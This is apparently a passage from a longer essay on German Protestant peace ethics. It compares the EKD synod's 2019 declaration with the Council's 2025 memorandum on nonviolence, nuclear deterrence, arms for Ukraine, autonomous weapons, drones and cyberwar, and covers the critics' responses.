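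In *Weshalb ist die Strategie der nuklearen Abschreckung eine friedensethische und friedenspolitische Schlüsselfrage?* (2020), a longer article on deterrence, Frey adds that the synod had largely isolated the EKD among the churches. The World Council of Churches rejected deterrence on moral grounds in 1983. In June 2019 the German Catholic commission Justitia et Pax said that the church must stop tolerating it, and Pope Francis condemned it in Nagasaki eleven days after the vote in Dresden. An ecumenical assembly of East German churches, also held in Dresden, had rejected the "spirit, logic and practice" of deterrence in 1989. The synod remembers that assembly with gratitude at the end of the declaration but does not repeat its rejection of deterrence.

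An alliance of 70 organisations against the bombs at Büchel was largely pleased and called the declaration a step in the right direction, although it regretted that the declaration did not demand their removal. Inga Blum of IPPNW, an international association of doctors against nuclear war, said that Germany could not sign the treaty until the bombs were gone. This is probably right politically, but the treaty legally allows a country that hosts another state's weapons to join first and have them removed afterwards.

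Brahms replied on the day of the vote, in the press release from the Konferenz für Friedensarbeit im Raum der EKD. He said he could understand that some people had hoped for clearer words, especially on nuclear weapons, but that the EKD had clearly spoken out for outlawing them and supported the ban treaty. He added that the way there would be long and need patience. This answers Gildemeister fairly well, but not Busch, who wanted to know why the synod had not set a deadline or asked for the removal of the bombs.

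On principle, the declaration goes further than any earlier EKD position in this dispute. In 1959 the church accepted deterrence for the time being, and in 2007 it rejected nuclear threats without agreeing on a policy. As Busch points out, the synod had already passed a resolution on outlawing nuclear weapons in 2010. In 2019, however, it backed a specific treaty that the German government opposed. The critics were disappointed mostly by how far the declaration departed from the draft, and on that point they were right. On Büchel, the synod even asked for less than the Bundestag, which in 2010 had called on the government, with cross-party support, to press for the removal of the American weapons.

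### Germany and the treaty in 2026

The ban treaty entered into force in January 2021. By September 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 were full members, but none of them had nuclear weapons or belonged to NATO. The members scheduled their first review conference for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York.

Germany has not signed the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. It sent observers to the members' meetings in 2022 and 2023, but said that joining would conflict with its NATO obligations, and it did not attend the meeting in March 2025. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to buy 35 American F-35 fighters to take over the nuclear role of the ageing Tornados at Büchel. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has also sought talks with France and Britain on nuclear protection for Europe, in addition to the American guarantee.

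The talks the synod wanted have not halted modernisation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. By then the EKD had become more cautious, conceding in its 2025 peace memorandum that possessing nuclear weapons can be politically necessary.

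## Did the priority of nonviolence hold up against its critics and the war in Ukraine?

The dispute over whether Christians may support military force at all was older than the disputes about weapons. The preparatory group had put nonviolence first without making it the only option, and Brahms defended this as the church's common ground. He told the members that the church had to endure the tension between those who wanted more and those who wanted less. He left open whether the debate would lead to a new memorandum.

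Bedford-Strohm argued against exclusive nonviolence in his opening report. He said that rejecting military force sometimes needs as much ethical justification as approving it, and gave the genocide in Rwanda as an example. He warned against a morality that works only until someone has to apply it to a real case. He also wanted the church to explain why prevention fails, and counted Germany's arms trade among the reasons.

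Rwanda is one of the hardest cases for a strict pacifist. The killing lasted roughly a hundred days, which left mediators little time, and UN soldiers were already in the country. Pacifists can correctly reply that governments had ignored warnings for months, but that leaves open what to do once the killing has started. Still, Rwanda does little to justify most of the Bundeswehr's missions, which were very different. Margot Käßmann, then chair of the EKD Council, had caused an uproar at the turn of 2010 by saying that nothing was good in Afghanistan.

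Two soldiers also defended force. Colonel Rogg cited Rwanda and the fight against the Islamic State (IS) in Syria as reasons for the church not to give up the duty to protect threatened groups, by military means if necessary. Lieutenant Colonel Mathias Meierhuber said that as a Christian he stood for a world without violence, but that force sometimes had to jam the wheel of evil, an image from Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the theologian whom the Nazis executed in 1945. Claudia Keller reports that a lieutenant colonel, presumably Meierhuber, added that parliament authorises the Bundeswehr's missions and that soldiers also help after disasters and rescue refugees at sea. This did not convince the pacifists in the synod, who could accept that a mission was legal and useful and still consider the killing it involved wrong.

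### What the news agencies picked out

Little of this dispute reached the public. On the day of the vote, epd led with climate protection as a way of securing peace, while dpa led with the demand for at least two percent of GDP for development and civil peace work. Both reported the call for sea rescue in the Mediterranean, but neither agency's closing report mentioned autonomous or nuclear weapons. Two days earlier, epd had listed the ban on autonomous weapons among the draft's demands.

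The agencies' choice is understandable, since the two percent demand came with a number and a link to Trump, and climate was the big subject of 2019. Reports in the church press and from peace groups gave more space to nuclear weapons. Christine Buchholz, the Left party's spokesperson on religion in the Bundestag, welcomed the emphasis on nonviolence but said the declaration lacked courage on the nuclear ban. She contrasted it with the 2007 memorandum, which had accepted force as a last resort, and called the change a step in the right direction, while the declaration's sharpest critic thought the same change was a disaster.

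### Johannes Fischer's "candyfloss world"

Johannes Fischer, an emeritus professor of theological ethics at the University of Zurich, published his critique, "Gewaltlos in einer Zuckerwattewelt" (Nonviolent in a candyfloss world), soon after the synod. A later book by Scherle, Pausch and Fischer reprints it next to the declaration.

Fischer first charged that the synod had departed from the 2007 position without saying so. He wrote that the declaration never mentions military means as law-preserving force and that it commits the church to consistent nonviolence. He argued that this commitment depends on a factual claim, the synod's appeal to experience with nonviolent methods in all areas of life. He asked which tested methods would have worked against IS, or against Hitler on the eve of the Second World War.

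Fischer then turned to Bonhoeffer, who had written that people can face situations where every choice brings guilt. Anyone who uses force is guilty of its consequences, but anyone who refuses may be guilty of abandoning the victims. Bonhoeffer concluded that responsible people must be ready to accept guilt. Fischer found no trace of this idea in the declaration.

Fischer's deepest objection was theological. The synod describes God's peace by listing things like a life in dignity, protection from violence and less injustice. For Fischer, these are conditions in the world that people bring about through politics. If Christians think that creating such conditions puts God's peace into practice, and if God's peace is nonviolent, they have to create them without violence and must therefore believe that this is always possible. In his view, that is how the synod arrived at its implausible claim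 about experience.

Fischer rejected pacifism that promises political results, but not Christian pacifism as such. A genuine pacifist, he wrote, gives up violence to bear witness to a different spirit, without counting on success and without illusions about evil. This can end in martyrdom, as it did for men whom Nazi Germany executed for refusing to fight.

The declaration's wording does not support his first charge. The synod restates the 2007 position, including law-preserving force. When it says that using force is always a defeat, it also assumes that force will sometimes be used. It wants military cyber commands to obey the rule of law and grants that automated weapons can protect soldiers, neither of which would make sense in a strictly pacifist text.

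Fischer also turned the synod's sentence about experience, which says that people are able to work on conflicts in all areas of life, into a claim that all conflicts can be solved. But he was right that something is missing. The synod restates the exception but hardly uses it, and does not say what a government should do when the other side refuses every nonviolent offer.

Fischer's theological objection is partly about how sharply to separate God's peace from human efforts. The synod does distinguish them, calling God's peace comprehensive and human efforts partial, whereas Fischer wanted a difference in kind. His distinction would make the declaration more consistent, but it would also leave the synod with less to say to a government.

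Christine Busch of the AGDF replied that the synod meant nonviolence as an ability people can learn, not as a technical guarantee, and had therefore asked for more peace education. She also countered Fischer with Bonhoeffer's 1934 speech on the Danish island of Fanø, in which he said that battles are won with God and not with weapons. Her example of a successful peace was Mozambique, where the Catholic community of Sant'Egidio mediated an end to the civil war in 1992. She wrote that the agreement still held, which was too generous, since fighting had broken out again in 2013 and a new peace agreement followed only in August 2019.

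But Busch did not dispute that the synod had changed its position. In her reading, the 2007 memorandum treated renouncing violence as one option among others, whereas the declaration builds on nonviolence as a principle. So a member of the preparatory group and its fiercest critic agreed on the direction of the change, but not on whether it was good. This makes Fischer's reading of the emphasis more credible, even though he was wrong about the wording.

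The Viennese theologian Ulrich Körtner went further than Fischer. He called the declaration radically pacifist and said the Protestant church was turning into a sect, a term the sociologist of religion Ernst Troeltsch used for communities of strict believers who keep their distance from the state and its use of force. Körtner cited the Barmen Declaration of 1934, in which Protestants resisting Nazi control of the church said that the state has the task of providing for justice and peace by threatening and using force. The label fits badly, because the synod asked the state for budgets, laws and treaties on nearly every page.

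### Arms for Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised the question of whether Germany should send weapons to a country that was asking for them to defend itself against conquest by a nuclear power. Neither Rwanda nor Afghanistan had raised this question.

The declaration could support arguments both for and against arming Ukraine. The synod had said that arms exports to crisis regions undermine the international peace order, and by 2022 Ukraine was clearly such a region. But the synod had also continued to accept law-preserving force, and defending a country against an illegal invasion is the clearest example of that. If Ukraine may defend itself, it is hard to explain why other countries may not supply it with weapons.

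Friedrich Kramer, bishop of the Evangelical Church in Central Germany, had just succeeded Brahms as the Council's peace commissioner and opposed arms deliveries to Ukraine. In a February 2023 interview, reprinted for schools in Claudius Verlag's *Waffenlieferungen an die Ukraine* (2025), he warned that people might one day call for marching with Ukraine as far as Moscow. He also thought it absurd to tell Germans to stop reading Dostoevsky because he was Russian.

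The same teaching material contrasts him with Annette Kurschus, then chair of the Council. She criticised radical pacifism and told the *Berliner Zeitung* that law-preserving force was legitimate under certain conditions. In February 2023, Bernhard Felmberg, the Protestant bishop for the armed forces, invoked the Barmen Declaration, as Körtner had done against the synod.

Kramer's worry about escalation was reasonable, since nobody could be sure how Russia would react to each new type of weapon. It does not justify opposing all arms deliveries, though, because by that reasoning a nuclear power could conquer any neighbour that needed outside help. The disagreement was still unresolved when the synod met in Magdeburg in November 2022, two months after the Council had decided to rework the church's peace ethics.

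### The Council's new memorandum

The result was the EKD's *Welt in Unordnung* (2025) ("World in disorder"), which the Council presented in November 2025, when the synod was again meeting in Dresden. The preparation included four conferences at Protestant academies, and the drafting team discussed its text with a "peace workshop" of church practitioners led by Kramer. The memorandum is a statement by the Council, so it does not formally repeal the synod's declaration, but the Council criticises the declaration by name. It agrees with the synod that inequality, climate change and tensions within society belong in a discussion of peace, but objects that the synod faded out the limits of civil conflict work and the need for an ethics of law-preserving force. This objection is close to Fischer's but fairer, because it implies that these subjects were present to begin with.

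The memorandum keeps the priority of nonviolence. The Council holds that civil means always come before force, and it puts Jesus's message of renouncing violence at the centre of the Bible's teaching on peace. The 2007 memorandum had named four parts of a just peace (protection from violence, freedom, relief from need and respect for cultural diversity) without saying whether one depends on another. The Council now calls protection from violence the basic good, because people who are being bombed can hardly build the rest. It adds that protection alone does not last, since wars often flare up again after a ceasefire that leaves injustice in place.

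The EKD holds that protection from violence includes a country's territorial integrity. It therefore concludes that imposed negotiations do not lead to a just peace and that Germany must invest in defence. In 2019 its synod had wanted two percent of GDP to go to prevention and development. The EKD Council warns that military spending takes money from other areas, and wants a debate about taxes so that the poor do not bear the cost.

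The memorandum also spells out when force is allowed, which the synod had not done. The Council rejects the idea of a just war but takes over the tests that belonged to it:

- There must be a grave threat to life and to commonly recognised law.
- Whoever uses force must have the authority to act on behalf of others.
- The aim must be to repel an attack and restore a life without violence.
- Milder means that would work equally well must be exhausted or unavailable.
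- The means must be suitable and do no more harm than necessary.
- The consequences must not be worse than the evil they prevent.
- Civilians and civilian buildings must not be targets.

The Council says that even someone who passes all these tests remains guilty before God's commandment, though not morally or legally. Fischer had missed this thought from Bonhoeffer in 2019.

The Council honours pacifism as a decision of conscience and as a useful irritant to politicians, but says it cannot be justified as a universal political ethic. It grants that nonviolent resistance has worked, even under repression. But most of these successes were against people's own governments, and there is hardly any evidence that nonviolence can defend a border.

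Busch had relied on evidence of this kind in a January 2020 newspaper column, citing a study of conflicts from 1900 to 2006 in which nonviolent movements succeeded twice as often as violent ones. The Council's distinction answers this well, but it doesn't take into account that military defence often fails too, or that countries have rarely prepared for nonviolent defence as extensively as for war.

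The Council held that other states have a right to help a country under attack but, outside alliances, no general ethical duty to send weapons. It said governments should weigh each case by the same tests and avoid escalation. Under this position, Kramer could still oppose a particular delivery, but not deliveries in general.

### The weapons passages compared

| | 2019 declaration | 2025 memorandum |
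|---|---|---|
| Nonviolence | Comes first, force only as a last resort | Comes first, but protection from violence is the basic good |
| Autonomous weapons | Binding ban | Warning about responsibility for decisions over life and death |
| Drones | No mention by name | Effects on civilians, soldiers and operators |
| Cyberwar | Mainly civil and defensive protection | European defence together with civil resilience |
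| Nuclear weapons | Steps towards signing the ban treaty | Outlawing ethically required, possession possibly necessary |

Autonomous weapons are less prominent in the memorandum than they were in 2019, and none of its ten opening core statements mentions them. In a paragraph on automated and partially autonomous weapons, the EKD says that artificial intelligence can make it unclear who is responsible for a military decision. It finds this especially threatening when a machine makes or prepares a decision over life and death. The concern about preparing decisions goes beyond the synod's demand for a ban, because it covers software that only suggests targets. The Council also argues, as the synod did not, that reconciliation after a war becomes harder if nobody can say who was guilty of a killing.

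The synod's committee had cut drones from the 2019 draft, but the Council discusses them by name. It writes that drones expose civilians to a constant threat and can wear down soldiers. It adds that drone operators sometimes see the effects of an attack more closely than other soldiers do, and sometimes experience killing as abstract. This is a better description than anything in the 2019 draft, but in that passage the Council does not ask whether Germany should have armed drones. Later it observes that citizens relate differently to a war in which their own soldiers are not in danger.

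The passages on cyberattacks have changed more. The synod had treated cyberattacks mainly as a matter for civil structures. The Council sees them as part of hybrid warfare, in which an attacker combines methods such as hacking, disinformation and cutting cables, and hides its own role. It wants a European defence against this, along with education and a resilient society, and it says that strict oppositions like "military versus civil" no longer describe such conflicts. But it also says that governments must not keep lowering the threshold for calling something a war, because that would also lower the threshold for answering with force. This limit is more useful than the synod's call for new international law, since a government can apply it now.

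The two texts differ most on nuclear weapons. The EKD still says that possessing them and threatening to use them contradict the spirit of just peace, and that outlawing them is ethically required. But it also says that possession can be politically necessary, because a country that gives them up could be in serious danger, and that those in charge incur guilt whatever they choose. The core statement on the subject calls for initiatives within NATO on how to organise security without nuclear weapons, but does not mention signing the ban treaty.

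In the preface, the Council's chair, Kirsten Fehrs, calls this situation transitional and says the church must want to overcome it. The Heidelberg Theses said much the same in 1959 with the words "still today", and in 2020 Frey feared that this wording would return. The Council is more open about the moral compromise than the Theses were, but it has the same difficulty, because a transition with no end date can last as long as the weapons exist.

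In one passage, the Council goes further than anything the synod discussed. It thinks a military response can count as self-defence against an imminent attack if a state is about to acquire weapons of mass destruction and has concretely threatened to use them, and diplomacy is exhausted. This is hard to reconcile with the preceding paragraph, where the Council insists on a narrow right of self-defence and recalls that the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. A state that is only about to acquire a weapon cannot yet attack with it, and governments can be badly wrong about what another state has, as they were about Iraq.

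### Reactions in 2025 and 2026

Peter Bürger, a Catholic theologian who opposes the memorandum, says the mainstream media mostly praised it, and he quotes ZDF television's headline about a "farewell to pacifism". The headline overstates the change, since the EKD had accepted force as a last resort in 2007 and never withdrew that position. Lohmann (2025), in *Friedensethik im Zeichen der Zeitenwende*, describes the memorandum as an attempt to keep the idea of just peace and adapt it to a different world. He writes that the 2007 text belonged to a golden age of international cooperation, when the Bundeswehr was turning into an army for missions abroad.

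Peace groups were appalled, above all by the passage on nuclear weapons. Lebenshaus Schwäbische Alb's *Umdenkschrift* (2026) collects critical replies, including statements from Christian members of the DFG-VK, a pacifist association, and from ICAN Germany, part of the international campaign for the nuclear ban treaty. ICAN Germany found ethical gaps and weaknesses in security policy. The alliance against the bombs at Büchel, which had been largely pleased with the synod in 2019, spoke of a "nuclear turning point" in the EKD. A second volume, OekIF's *Umdenkschrift Zwei* (2026), followed.

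*Wenn sie sagen* (Casa Comun, 2026), from an ecumenical network, accuses the Council of siding with the powerful. The charge fairly describes the Council's support for higher defence spending, which the government also wanted, but it is less fair to the memorandum as a whole. The Council distances itself from the fashionable word "Kriegstüchtigkeit" (readiness for war) and asks for arms control alongside rearmament.

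Johannes Fischer was the least expected critic, since the Council had adopted much of what he demanded in 2019. In *Friedensethik als Begriffskonstruktion*, published in the German pastors' journal, Fischer (2026) asks whether a church should publish answers to disputed questions as the Protestant position at all. He would rather the church helped people decide for themselves whether to follow Jesus's command of nonviolence consistently or to take political responsibility out of love for their neighbour. His objection has some force, because the Council says it wants to sharpen consciences and offers no ready-made answers, yet it gives a verdict on pacifism as a political ethic.

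Reiner Anselm (2026), a theologian who co-chaired the drafting team, defends an ethics of prudence that accepts that competing interests are hard to weigh. He thinks the church's own contribution should be education, dialogue, resilience and work against polarisation.
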